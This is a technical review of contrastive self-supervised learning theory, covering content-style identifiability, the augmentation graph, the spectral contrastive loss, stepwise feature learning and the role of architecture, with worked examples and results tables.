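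|---|---|---|
| All variables independent, all style changes every time | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| All variables independent, each style variable changes 75% of the time | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Variables also correlated within content and within style | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| Content also causes style | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The 0.80 is consistent with the theorem because when content influences style, content partly predicts style. For example, even if an encoder represented only an animal's species, a probe could predict that a polar bear is standing on something white. The 0.37 arises instead because correlated content takes up less room, which leaves some of the five outputs free for style. So when a probe finds style in a representation, further checks are needed to determine whether the encoder stored it directly.

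### Causal3DIdent

The same researchers then built Causal3DIdent, a set of rendered images for which they knew every hidden variable. Each image shows one of seven kinds of object, such as a teapot, a hare or a dragon, above a coloured ground and under a coloured spotlight. An object's kind influences its rotation, position and hue. Hares, for example, tend to have a hue between those of the ground and the spotlight, because real hares blend into their surroundings.

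They trained encoders with SimCLR's loss and eight outputs. They made the views either by ordinary augmentation or by changing chosen hidden variables and using the rendering for the new values. The second method is much closer to what the theorem assumes. "Small" crops keep 8–100% of the image, as in SimCLR, and "large" crops keep 80–100%. The class column shows accuracy, which is 0.14 for guessing, and the other columns show $R^2$ values.

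| How the views differ | Class | Object position | Spotlight position | Object hue | Background hue | Object rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
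| Image rotation | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Re-rendered with new hues | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Re-rendered with new positions | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.29 |

The theorem predicts quite well what the encoder drops. Colour distortion removed hue, and crops removed position. When re-rendering changed all the hues, the score for background hue fell to 0.00 while the score for object hue stayed at 0.30, probably because the kind of object partly predicts its hue.

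It is less good at predicting what the encoder keeps. An object's class never changes between views, so it should always survive. It did under re-rendering, but under small crops alone, class accuracy was no better than guessing, and the encoder kept almost nothing except the background hue. In Tian and colleagues' videos, the encoder also captured the background at the expense of the digit. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suspect that when the number of negatives is limited, the encoder can tell images apart without some of the content.

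Adding colour distortion to small crops raised class accuracy from 0.14 to 1.00, and the same change worked for SimCLR on ImageNet. The encoder must also have kept the spotlight's position, which scored 0.93 despite being independent of the class. Von Kügelgen and colleagues' own scores therefore don't support their description of class as the only content left under this combination. An object's shading probably shows where the light is, and neither cropping nor colour distortion removes shading.

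They also examined the layer before the projection head's output and concluded that it is better because it keeps more content, while keeping little extra style. Their results support the first claim but not the second. With re-rendered hues, the score for one coordinate of the object's position rose from 0.15 at the output to 0.88 in the earlier layer. But with re-rendered positions, where position is style, the average position score also rose, from 0.16 to about 0.81. That fits Chen and colleagues' explanation of why the earlier layer is more useful.

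A useless variable can survive augmentation. In a test on real photographs of objects moved by a robot arm, camera height scored 1.00 under every combination of crops and colour distortion, while object shape never scored above 0.03. However, the images were only 64 pixels wide, and even a supervised network trained on the unaltered images scored just 0.25 on shape.

### Where real augmentations break the assumptions

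Cropping violates the assumptions most clearly. Suppose one crop of the dog photograph contains only grass. Either the augmentation has removed the breed, so breed is not content, or the crop still counts as a picture of that dog, with the dog out of frame. In the second case $f$ isn't invertible, because nobody can recover the breed from the grass. Invertibility can also fail without cropping when one object hides another. *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (2021) gives the example of a ball that could be behind a tree or behind a robot, when the image doesn't show which.

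Other augmentations change more than their names suggest. Rotating a Causal3DIdent image also moves the object. Colour distortion shifts colours in about three independent ways, but each hue in the dataset varies in only one way, so the distortion produces images that the renderer could not.

Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024), in *InfoNCE*, argue that a strict split into content and style is unrealistic, because a crop of just a few pixels changes almost every variable to some extent. Their model replaces the split with a scale:

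$$p(z^+ \mid z) \propto \exp\left(-(z^+ - z)^\top \Lambda\, (z^+ - z)\right)$$

Here $z$ and $z^+$ are the hidden variables of the two views, and $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix with one positive weight per variable. Variables with large weights barely change between the views, like content, while those with small weights change a lot, like style. The AnInfoNCE loss learns these weights during training. On ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled images, it recovered information that InfoNCE had lost, but classification accuracy fell. Methods that retain style have to balance keeping more of the hidden variables against classifying well.

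### Learning from pairs that occur naturally

Views can also occur naturally, as with successive video frames or a photograph and its caption. *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2023) extends the theory to pairs of different kinds of data by giving each view its own map from the hidden variables. *Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance* (Zhang, Ghaemi and colleagues, 2026) addresses a further difficulty with natural pairs, which is that one view may be compatible with many others. For example, a car in one frame may turn left or right in the next, and an encoder that can't predict the turn can lower its loss by ignoring the car's direction.

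Their method, AdaSSL, adds a variable $r$ that describes what changed. A small network infers $r$ from the representations of both views. A second function uses $r$ to edit the first view's representation, and the loss compares the result with the second view's representation. The justification is an identity for mutual information:

$$I(f(x); f(x^+)) = I(f(x), r; f(x^+)) - I(r; f(x^+) \mid f(x))$$

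Here $f$ is the encoder, and $x$ and $x^+$ are the two views. The last term is why training has to penalise $r$ for carrying too much information. Without a penalty, $r$ could copy the second view's representation, and the encoder would have nothing to learn.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on 3DIdent, the teapot-only predecessor of Causal3DIdent. They made pairs by drawing two scenes at random and copying some variables from one to the other. InfoNCE recovered the hidden variables with an average $R^2$ of 0.34 using ordinary augmentations and 0.82 using the new pairs, while the best version of AdaSSL reached 0.93. No variable stays the same in every pair, so there is no content under the strict definition, but the encoder still learned nearly everything. In videos of moving digits whose speed changed at random, AdaSSL also kept information about speed, which BYOL tended to lose, without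 getting worse at recognising the digits.

The gains on photographs of faces were smaller. Zhang and colleagues paired different photographs of the same celebrity and used linear probes to detect 40 attributes in photographs of people the encoder had never seen. They report $F_1$ scores, which penalise both missed and false detections and have a maximum of 1.

| Pairs and method | Weak augmentation | Strong augmentation |
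|---|---|---|
| Two views of one photograph, InfoNCE | 0.270 | 0.597 |
| Two photographs of one person, InfoNCE | 0.547 | 0.578 |
| Two photographs of one person, AdaSSL | 0.578 | 0.601 |

Natural pairs doubled the score when augmentation was weak. With strong augmentation, they did slightly worse than ordinary pairs under InfoNCE and slightly better under AdaSSL. The pairing also required knowing who was in each photograph, which unlabelled collections don't record. AdaSSL doesn't yet have a counterpart to the content theorem, so nobody can predict which variables it will recover.

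## Predicting which features are learned first from overlaps between views

The content theorem sorts hidden variables into those that augmentation never changes and those that it sometimes changes, but many real features fall in between. A crop occasionally cuts off the part of a dog that shows its breed, and colour jitter often leaves a red ball looking red. *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) develops a theory that gives each feature a number based on how often views of different images coincide. Features that survive augmentation more reliably get higher numbers, and an encoder with few outputs learns the features with the highest numbers.

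### The augmentation graph

The theory uses a graph whose nodes are all the views that augmentation could produce from any image. The weight of the edge between two views $x$ and $x'$ is the probability of getting that pair by picking a random image and augmenting it twice:

$$w_{xx'} = \mathbb{E}_{\bar{x}}\left[\mathcal{A}(x \mid \bar{x})\,\mathcal{A}(x' \mid \bar{x})\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{A}(x \mid \bar{x})$ is the probability that augmenting the image $\bar{x}$ gives the view $x$. A crop of a cat and a crop of a dog have a weight of practically zero, because no image could produce both. The graph covers every image that could occur, since two images in a training set almost never produce the same view. (Critics object that views of real images barely overlap even then.)

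Some views are more common than others, so HaoChen and colleagues divide the weight of the edge between views $x$ and $x'$ by $\sqrt{w_x w_{x'}}$, where $w_x$ is the total weight of the edges at $x$. The results form the normalised adjacency matrix $\bar{A}$, which has one row and one column per view.

A small example shows what the matrix contains. Suppose each image shows an object that is round or square and red or blue, with a fair coin flip deciding each attribute. Each view flips the shape with probability 0.05 and the colour with probability $p$. There are then only four possible views, all equally common, and each entry of $\bar{A}$ depends only on how the two views differ:

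| How the two views differ | Entry at $p = 0.01$ | Entry at $p = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.887 | 0.471 |
| Shape only | 0.093 | 0.049 |
| Colour only | 0.018 | 0.434 |
| Shape and colour | 0.002 | 0.046 |

At $p = 0.01$, views link mostly to other views of the same color. At $p = 0.4$, a red round view links almost as strongly to a blue round view as to itself, and the graph separates by shape rather than by color.

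### The loss factorises the matrix

HaoChen and colleagues designed a loss, the spectral contrastive loss, that connects training to this matrix:

$$\mathcal{L}(f) = -2\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(x)^\top f(x^-)\right)^2\right]$$

The encoder $f$ outputs $k$ numbers, $x$ and $x^+$ are a positive pair, and $x^-$ is an independent random view. Like InfoNCE, the loss rewards similarity between positives and penalises similarity to negatives, but it uses squares where InfoNCE uses exponentials. In HaoChen and colleagues' experiments, the loss performed about as well as SimCLR without needing a large batch.

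Minimising this loss is the same as factorising $\bar{A}$, which takes four steps to show:

1. Look for a list of $k$ numbers $u_x$ for each view, such that the products $u_x^\top u_{x'}$ come as close as possible to the entries of $\bar{A}$. This means minimising the sum of $(\bar{A}_{xx'} - u_x^\top u_{x'})^2$ over all pairs.
2. Write $u_x = \sqrt{w_x}\, f(x)$, let $q$ stand for the product $f(x)^\top f(x')$, and expand the square. Each pair of views then contributes
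$$\frac{w_{xx'}^2}{w_x w_{x'}} - 2\,w_{xx'}\,q + w_x w_{x'}\,q^2$$
3. Add up the pairs. The first term doesn't involve the encoder, so training can't change it. In the second, $w_{xx'}$ is the probability of drawing the two views as a positive pair. In the third, $w_x w_{x'}$ is the probability of drawing them independently. The total is therefore the spectral contrastive loss plus a constant.
4. Apply the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, a classical result about approximating matrices. The best approximation with $k$ numbers per view keeps the $k$ eigenvectors of $\bar{A}$ with the largest eigenvalues and drops the rest.

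An eigenvector of $\bar{A}$ assigns a number to every view. Dividing each number by $\sqrt{w_x}$ gives a feature of views, called an eigenfunction. If the feature isn't constant, its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the correlation between its values in the two views of a positive pair. An eigenvalue of 1 means that augmentation never changes the feature, and 0 means that one view's value doesn't help to predict the other's. An encoder with $k$ outputs that reaches the lowest possible loss learns the $k$ eigenfunctions that augmentation preserves best.

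### Shape against colour

In the example, the shape code is +1 for round and −1 for square. Each view flips the code 5% of the time, so its average over views of the same input is 0.9 times its original value. The two views flip independently, so the correlation between their shapes is $0.9^2 = 0.81$. If colour flips with probability $p$, the same argument gives a correlation of $(1-2p)^2$. The product of the shape and colour codes is also an eigenfunction. If red is +1 and blue is −1, the product is +1 when the input is red and round or blue and square, and −1 otherwise.

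| Feature | Eigenvalue | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.05$ | $p = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Colour | $(1-2p)^2$ | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| Combined | $0.81(1-2p)^2$ | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.03 |

The constant feature always has the highest eigenvalue and takes up one output under the spectral loss, so an encoder with two outputs has room for one non-constant feature. At $p = 0.01$ that feature is colour, and a linear probe for shape does no better than guessing. At $p = 0.4$ it is shape, and a probe for colour fails. At $p = 0.05$ colour and shape have equal eigenvalues, and the loss doesn't favour either.

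A single number gives a lower loss when it records colour alone than when it records both attributes, for instance as colour plus half of shape, which takes four different values. With one non-constant feature of eigenvalue or correlation $\lambda$, the lowest achievable loss is $-1-\lambda^2$. At $p = 0.01$ this is −1.92 for colour alone, −1.78 for an equal mixture of colour and shape, and −1.66 for shape alone.

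A second non-constant output adds shape, and a third adds the combined feature. A linear probe needs the third output for labels such as "red and round, or blue and square", because no weighted sum of shape and colour can identify them. At $p = 0.4$, learning colour as well as shape lowers the loss by only 0.0016, even when the encoder has an unused output.

Two features that every augmentation preserves both have an eigenvalue of 1, so the graph can't rank them. It therefore doesn't explain why the encoder in Tian and colleagues' video experiment learned the background but not the digit when the views shared both.

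An output also need not correspond to a single feature. Rotating the outputs leaves every product $f(x)^\top f(x')$ unchanged, so an encoder can mix colour and shape across two outputs without raising the loss. A linear probe can undo the mixing, but someone inspecting the outputs one at a time would not find either feature on its own. In *Identifiable Contrastive Learning with Automatic Feature Importance Discovery*, Zhang, Wang and Wang (2023) removed this freedom by giving each output a learned importance weight and penalising correlations between outputs. At the lowest loss, the weights equal the eigenvalues (if these all differ), so in the example at $p = 0.01$ an encoder with three outputs would have weights of 1, 0.96 and 0.81. In their test on 100 ImageNet classes, the images that most strongly activated an important output tended to show similar things, more so than for an unimportant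 output.

### Which features come first in time

The eigenvalues determine which features get a limited number of outputs. They can also affect when the encoder learns each one. Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*, solved the training of a linear encoder with a slightly simplified Barlow Twins loss. If the encoder's weights start out aligned with the features, the strength $s_j$ of the $j$-th feature changes as

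$$\frac{ds_j}{dt} = 4\gamma_j s_j\left(1 - \gamma_j s_j^2\right)$$

where $\gamma_j$ is an eigenvalue of the matrix of average products between the two views' inputs. A small $s_j$ grows exponentially at a rate of $4\gamma_j$, then levels off. The feature stays negligible until about

$$\tau_j = \frac{-\log\left(s_j(0)^2\,\gamma_j\right)}{8\gamma_j}$$

and then appears quickly. Simon and colleagues also derived, less formally, that training from any very small starting weights follows nearly the same path.

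If the encoder's inputs are just the codes for shape and colour, these eigenvalues are exactly 0.81 and $(1-2p)^2$. Suppose the starting strength is $s_j(0)^2 = 10^{-6}$ and time is the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate. At $p = 0.01$, colour appears at time 1.8 and shape at 2.2. At $p = 0.4$, shape still appears at 2.2, but colour appears only at 53, about 25 times later. Stopping training at time 10 in this second case would leave the encoder without colour, although longer training would have added it.

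With this loss, the order in which features are learned also affects which ones the encoder ends up with. Any features with positive eigenvalues can bring the loss to zero if there are enough of them to fill the outputs. The encoder learns the ones with the highest eigenvalues because they grow fastest and fill the outputs before the others have grown noticeably.

Simon and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 encoders on small photographs with SimCLR, Barlow Twins and VICReg. With small starting weights and a low learning rate, the outputs gained one dimension at a time, and the loss fell in steps. With ordinary settings, the steps were less sharp, and the encoder sometimes seemed to learn a few dimensions at once. The researchers did not immediately see steps with BYOL.

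These experiments support the idea that encoders learn features in sequence. They are weaker evidence that the augmentation graph alone sets the order, because in a deep network the relevant eigenvalues also depend on how the network processes its input. Predictions based on the untrained ResNets agreed poorly with what the networks later learned, while predictions based on the trained networks captured a little over half of the learned dimensions.

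### The best basis for nearly invariant functions

SimCLR doesn't use the spectral loss, so it is not obvious that the same eigenfunctions matter for it. Johnson, El Hanchi and Maddison (2022), in *Contrastive Learning Can Find an Optimal Basis for Approximately View-Invariant Functions*, connected the two through the positive-pair kernel:

$$K_+(x, x') = \frac{w_{xx'}}{w_x\, w_{x'}}$$

The kernel gives how many times more likely two views are to occur as a positive pair than as independent draws. In the example at $p = 0.01$, it is 3.5 for identical views and 0.0075 for views that differ in both shape and colour. Johnson and colleagues showed that InfoNCE, a logistic contrastive loss and the spectral loss are all lowest when the model's similarity score equals this ratio. For the first two losses, the score is calculated by dividing the usual similarity by the temperature and taking the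 exponential. InfoNCE determines the ratio only up to a constant factor within each connected part of the graph. Applying kernel principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main directions of variation, to $K_+$ gives the eigenfunctions of the augmentation graph.

They also related the eigenvalues to invariance. For an eigenfunction $\phi$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ and an average square of 1,

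$$\mathbb{E}\,|\phi(x) - \phi(x^+)|^2 = 2(1 - \lambda)$$

where $x$ and $x^+$ are again a positive pair. The example agrees. At $p = 0.01$, two views have different colours 1.98% of the time. The codes then differ by 2, so the average squared difference is $4 \times 0.0198 = 0.079$, which equals $2 \times (1 - 0.9604)$.

Now suppose that all anyone knows about a future task is that its target $g$ changes little between views, so that the average squared difference is at most $\varepsilon$. Write $g$ as a weighted sum of eigenfunctions with weights $c_i$. The condition becomes $\sum_i (2-2\lambda_i)\,c_i^2 \leq \varepsilon$, which allows large weights only on eigenfunctions with $\lambda_i$ close to 1. If the encoder keeps the top $d$ eigenfunctions, the squared error of the best linear predictor is at most

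$$\sum_{i>d} c_i^2 \leq \frac{\varepsilon}{2(1-\lambda_{d+1})}$$

Johnson and colleagues proved that no other set of $d$ features has a smaller worst-case error. In the example at $p = 0.01$, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.079 is just large enough to allow colour itself as the target. At that $\varepsilon$, the worst-case error is 0.21 for an encoder that keeps the constant and colour, but 1 for an encoder that keeps the constant and shape, because it can't predict colour at all.

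This makes the eigenfunctions a good default when the task is unknown, but they may not be best for a particular task. For example, the second encoder would be better for a task that depends on shape. The proof also assumes that the task uses the same distribution of views as training.

Johnson and colleagues tested whether trained encoders find these features, using two artificial datasets for which they could calculate the kernel exactly. Several losses and network designs recovered the eigenfunctions well after tuning. Restricting the outputs, for example by reducing their number or fixing their length, made the match worse, as did weak augmentation. In the second dataset, each view was a random sample of pixels from a handwritten digit, and the more pixels a view kept, the fewer eigenfunctions the encoders recovered. This problem comes partly from the analysis, since it also occurred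 with the exact kernel. Eigenfunctions are hard to tell apart when many of their eigenvalues are close to 1.

### When a linear probe can find the classes

An encoder is useful only if the features it keeps also separate the classes. HaoChen and colleagues proved a guarantee of this separation that depends on two properties of the graph.

The first quantity, $\alpha$, is the error rate of the best possible classifier that sees a single view. It is small when images of different classes rarely produce the same view. The other, $\rho_i$, measures how hard it is to cut the graph into $i$ pieces. For each piece, take the share of its edge weight that leads to other pieces. Then choose the cut that makes the largest of these shares as small as possible, and that share is $\rho_i$. With $r$ classes and at least $2r$ outputs, the error of the best linear probe satisfies

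$$\text{error} \leq \tilde{O}\left(\frac{\alpha}{\rho_{\lfloor k/2 \rfloor}^2}\right)$$

where $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithms of $k$. The guarantee also assumes unlimited unlabelled images, a network that can represent the ideal features, and training that finds the lowest loss.

The views of a class don't all have to resemble each other. Two French bulldogs may look different but still be connected through a series of other bulldogs, each sharing views with the next. A class may even split into several clusters, such as breeds that share no views, if the encoder has more than twice as many outputs as there are clusters in the whole graph. One encoder can then serve tasks that group the clusters differently, such as identifying breeds or telling dogs from cats. However, the links have to join images of the same class, and similar lawns in the background can link dogs to cats.

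The proof treats the labels as a feature with a value for every view. If two views of one image rarely have different labels, this feature changes little along the edges of the graph. Features outside the top $k$ eigenfunctions change a lot along the edges, so they can make up only a small part of the labels. When all views are equally common, the average squared error of the best linear predictor is at most $\alpha/(1-\lambda_{k+1})$. Cheeger's inequality, a result from graph theory, then relates $1-\lambda_{k+1}$ to $\rho$.

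The example shows how much precision the last step loses. Suppose the task is to predict shape, coded as 0 or 1, from an encoder that keeps only the constant and colour at $p = 0.01$. The bound that uses the eigenvalue is $0.05/0.19 = 0.26$, and the true error is 0.25, the same as from predicting one half for every view. But for colour with four outputs, $\alpha/\rho^2$ is about 26 even before including the hidden constants, and an error rate can't exceed 1. The guarantee shows which properties of the graph help, but it can be far too loose to predict accuracy.

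### Why stronger augmentation helps until classes merge

*An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*, by Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025), uses the same idea to explain the inverted U that Tian and colleagues found. It extends *Chaos is a Ladder* (2022), which introduced the assumption that overlapping views connect all images in a class. In this version of the graph, each node is a whole image, and an edge joins two images that can produce the same view. For example, close crops of two different cars may show similar tyres. Training pulls each tyre view towards the other views of its own car, so it also pulls the two cars together.

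Without any overlap, contrastive training can fail completely. Suppose the encoder maps all the views of each image to one point and scatters these points at random over the sphere. Wang and Isola's two measures, alignment and uniformity, are then as good as they can be, but the classes are mixed at random, so a classifier choosing among $K$ classes is right about $1/K$ of the time. Good scores on the two measures therefore don't guarantee that images of the same class end up together.

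If the images of each class form a connected graph, alignment can bring them together along its edges. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest distance between the representations of a positive pair, and let $D$ measure how many edges separate images of the same class. Zhang and colleagues proved that a simple classifier's loss exceeds the contrastive loss (both rescaled for comparison) by at most

$$2D\varepsilon + 4\sqrt{\beta} + \frac{e}{\sqrt{M}}$$

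where $\beta$ is the probability that two views of one image have different labels and $M$ is the number of negatives. Stronger augmentation adds edges, which shortens the paths and reduces $D$. Eventually it also makes views of different classes coincide, and $\beta$ rises.

Zhang and colleagues analysed a model in which each class is a cloud of points and augmentation adds random noise. With weak noise, every image is isolated. As the noise grows, images of the same class start to connect. Once it reaches half the distance between the two closest class centres, classes begin to merge. In a simulation with two classes, accuracy peaked at a noise strength of 0.5, where every image was within two connections of the others in its class and none was connected to an image in the other class. With much stronger noise, accuracy fell to 50%.

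They also varied the crop size on CIFAR-10:

| Share of the image each crop keeps | Linear-probe accuracy (%) | Edges in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| 99–100% | 25 | Few, with most images isolated |
| 8–100% | 75 | 96.4% within a class |
| 1–3% | 29 | 87.6% between classes |

With ten equally common classes, about 90% of random pairs belong to different classes, so the share of edges between classes for the smallest crops is close to chance. The results fit the theory, but the edges are approximate. Zhang and colleagues could not check directly whether two photographs share a view, so they drew an edge when a pretrained encoder gave similar representations to some views of the two photographs. The percentages therefore depend partly on the encoder and the similarity threshold.

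The same idea gave them a way to compare augmentations without labels. For each view, they check whether some view of another image is closer to it than the farthest view of its own image. The share of views for which this is true is the average confusion ratio, ACR. It kept rising with augmentation strength even after accuracy had started to fall, so it is not a good guide by itself. They therefore compared its values before and after training:

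$$\text{ARC} = \frac{1 - \text{ACR}_{\text{final}}}{1 - \text{ACR}_{\text{initial}}}$$

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, this ratio closely followed linear-probe accuracy as the kind of augmentation or the strength of cropping and colour jitter changed. Each kind was tested alone, so it is less clear how well the ratio ranks complete sets of augmentations. Computing the ratio also requires training an encoder with each candidate.

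### How many images, labels and augmentations

In HaoChen and colleagues' analysis, a more complex network needs more unlabelled images to come within a given distance of the ideal error, and halving that distance takes about four times as many. The number of labelled images needed depends on the number of outputs and classes but not on the network's complexity, which helps to explain why a pretrained encoder needs few labels.

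Oberman (2026), in *Fast Rates for Semi-Supervised Learning via Data-Augmentation Graph Regularization*, found a faster rate for a classifier that spreads labels along the edges of the augmentation graph. With $n_L$ labels, the expected error is at most

$$\frac{C}{n_L} + R_{\text{DA}}(y)$$

The second term is roughly proportional to the weight of the edges that join images with different labels. Halving the first term takes twice as many labels, whereas the usual rate of $1/\sqrt{n_L}$ would require four times as many. This faster rate holds only if the graph splits into connected parts of similar size, and it applies only to unlabelled images already in the graph.

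Oberman suggests estimating $R_{\text{DA}}$ from a small labelled sample to rank sets of augmentations before collecting more labels. In the shape-and-colour example, if the task is to name the shape, 9.5% of the edge weight joins different labels whatever the value of $p$. The ranking would therefore be a tie between $p = 0.01$ and $p = 0.4$, even though an encoder with one non-constant output learns shape only at $p = 0.4$. $R_{\text{DA}}$ does not reflect this difference because Oberman's classifier uses the whole graph, while an encoder keeps only the graph's top eigenfunctions. In Oberman's controlled experiment, the loss used for training levelled off as the bound predicts, but the classification error kept falling as the number of labels grew, so the second term is not a hard limit on accuracy.

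Making more augmented copies of each image can also help, even though the copies are not independent. In *An Analysis of Self-Supervised Pre-Training with Dependent Samples*, Fleissner, Ghoshdastidar and Kpotufe (2026) studied how accurately one can estimate the directions that augmentation changes least from $m$ images and $L$ transformations. They compared applying every transformation to every image with splitting the images into $L$ groups and applying a different transformation to each group. Splitting avoids dependence between copies, and its error bound falls as $1/\sqrt{m}$. The bound for applying every transformation to every image is never worse.

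The size of the improvement depends on the transformation. For a smooth version of solarisation, the main term of the bound falls as $1/\sqrt{mL}$, where $m$ is the number of images and $L$ is the number of transformations, so quadrupling either one halves it. Adding noise to single pixels gives a similar gain of about $\sqrt{L}$ if the network layer is wide enough. Random masking gives a gain of about $\sqrt{d}$ when the number of masks is close to the image's dimension $d$.

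Adding transformations can change which directions count as stable, so it does not always help. If the masks together cover every pixel, no part of the image remains unchanged, and a precise estimate of the most stable directions may no longer help with the task. Fleissner and colleagues analysed a fixed layer of a shallow network and a fixed list of transformations. SimCLR trains the whole network and draws new random augmentations at every step, so their rates may not apply to it.

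## Allowing for the architecture and the statistics of the images

The augmentation graph ranks features by how little augmentation changes them, regardless of the encoder. The ranking is only informative if views of different images overlap. If every view could have come from only one image, the graph splits into a separate piece for each image. Any feature that is constant on each piece then has an eigenvalue of 1, so useful features tie with useless ones. What the encoder learns then depends on its architecture, how it is trained and the statistics of the images.

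### When views of different images never overlap

Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, proved that when no two images share an augmented view, every encoder with far fewer output dimensions than there are images has a nearly useless counterpart whose loss is no higher. For example, an encoder might place all the views of each of four photographs at one corner of a square, with two dogs on the left and two cats on the right. Swapping the top dog with the top cat leaves the loss unchanged, because the photographs still occupy the same four corners. But each class now lies on a diagonal, so no straight line separates dogs from cats.

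The general proof has three steps:

1. Give all views of an image the same representation, namely their average. This can't raise the loss.
2. Shuffle these representations among the images. If all images are equally common, the loss stays the same, because it depends only on how the points are arranged and not on which image is at which point.
3. Count the possible labellings. There are roughly $2^N$ ways to divide $N$ images into two equal classes, but a linear classifier that uses $d$ numbers can produce only about $N^d$ different labellings. Some shuffle must therefore put the true labels far from anything the classifier can produce.

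After that shuffle, the classifier's error is at least $\tfrac{1}{2} - O(\sqrt{d \log N / N})$. For a million images and 128 outputs, the constants in the proof give an error of at least 47%, compared with 50% for guessing. If the representations must have a fixed length, averaging isn't allowed, but a similar proof swaps individual views made with the same random draws.

To find out whether views of real photographs overlap, Saunshi and colleagues took 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of the same class and trained a network to tell which of them had produced a new view. It was right more than 99.5% of the time, even with SimCLR's full set of augmentations. This is a serious problem for HaoChen and colleagues' guarantee. If a classifier can identify the source image with error $\tau$, then

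$$1 - \lambda_{k+1} \leq \frac{2\tau}{1 - k/N}$$

where $k$ is the number of outputs. With $\tau = 0.005$ and far fewer outputs than images, the right-hand side is about 0.01. The bound on the linear probe's error, $\alpha/(1-\lambda_{k+1})$, is then above 1 unless $\alpha$ is below about 1%. The test may understate the overlap, however, because the graph includes every image that could occur, and some of those would be much more alike than any two of the 5,000.

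### Equal loss, different accuracy

The proof shows that bad encoders exist, but not that training produces them. Saunshi and colleagues first tested this on artificial data. Each input was a list of 50 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label depended on a weighted sum of the first ten. Augmentation left those ten unchanged and shrank the other 40 by random amounts. Shrinking preserved the signs, so each view still identified its input.

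| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed to be useful | 4.939 | 100 |
| Constructed to be useless | 4.939 | 50 |
| Two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1 |
| Two-layer network with a penalty on large weights | 5.040 | 89.5 |
| Linear | 5.134 | 99.5 |

The linear encoder had the highest loss of the five but almost perfect accuracy. It can't compute a sign, so shrinking a number always changes the encoder's output. The correlation between two views is 0.75 for a shrunken number and 1 for an unchanged one, so the loss favors the ten useful numbers. A more flexible network can learn to compute signs, which have a correlation of 1 for all 50 numbers, so the loss no longer favors the useful ten. The training procedure also mattered, since the penalty on large weights raised accuracy by 15 points while barely changing the loss.

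Saunshi and colleagues then compared three architectures on CIFAR-10. ResNet-18 is a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the picture. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the picture into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other, and MLP-Mixer does something similar with simpler layers. With SimCLR's full augmentations, all three reached similar accuracy at similar loss. The differences grew when they removed cropping and then flipping.

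The architectures differed most when the researchers added a deliberate shortcut. They replaced 16 pixels in every view with a code computed from the original image, so that any two views of an image carried the same code. ViT and MLP-Mixer reached a much lower loss than ResNet-18, but their accuracy was close to chance. ResNet-18 made little use of the code and classified about as well as it did without it. Both the code and the pictured object are content by the content theorem's definition, and the augmentations don't predict which of the two a given architecture will learn.

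The same thing happened with text. Saunshi and colleagues trained three encoders on news articles and tested whether a linear classifier could identify each article's topic. The simplest, which averaged the word vectors and ignored word order, reached about 90% accuracy with all four kinds of augmentation. A transformer trained on views with 30% of the words missing reached a very low loss but classified poorly. When each view was the first or second half of an article, both the transformer and a recurrent network failed. Adding the whole article as a third possible view fixed both. Overlap theories don't explain this improvement, because using whole articles makes it less likely that two different articles share a view.

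### Counting only the features an encoder can compute

HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, repaired the graph theory by restricting it to functions that the architecture can compute. Suppose the views fall into $m$ equally large clusters, each containing many images, and the task gives every view in a cluster the same label. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a positive pair falls in two different clusters. For any function the encoder can compute, take its average squared difference between positive pairs within a cluster and divide it by the average squared difference between random pairs in that cluster. Let $\beta$ be the smallest value this ratio can take. If the encoder has $m$ outputs and can represent the clusters, the squared error of the best linear classifier is at most

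$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta} \cdot \frac{1}{1 - m\alpha}$$

When no two images share a view, an unrestricted encoder can assign each image its own value, constant across all its views, which makes $\beta$ zero and the bound useless. Restricting the encoder can keep $\beta$ well above zero even when the images within a cluster share no views. A cluster of dog photographs then stays together because the network can't separate the photographs without also responding to differences between views of the same photograph.

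The restriction can greatly reduce the number of outputs needed. HaoChen and Ma proved that a linear encoder needs only ten outputs in a version of the 50-number example where the label is one of the ten unchanged numbers. An unrestricted encoder can reach the lowest loss and still fail with as many as $2^{49}$ outputs, or about 560 trillion. They also analysed inputs in which a short pattern, which can appear anywhere, determines the label. For these inputs, a convolutional network needs fewer outputs than a fully connected one because it can use the same filter at every position.

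To see how this works in real networks, they trained four architectures on CIFAR-10 to produce $m$ uncorrelated features that change as little as possible between views. The table gives the average squared change, which is 0 for a perfectly invariant feature.

| Number of features | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 | Wide ResNet | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.131 | 0.053 | 0.080 | 0.072 |
| 30 | 0.166 | 0.090 | 0.093 | 0.108 |
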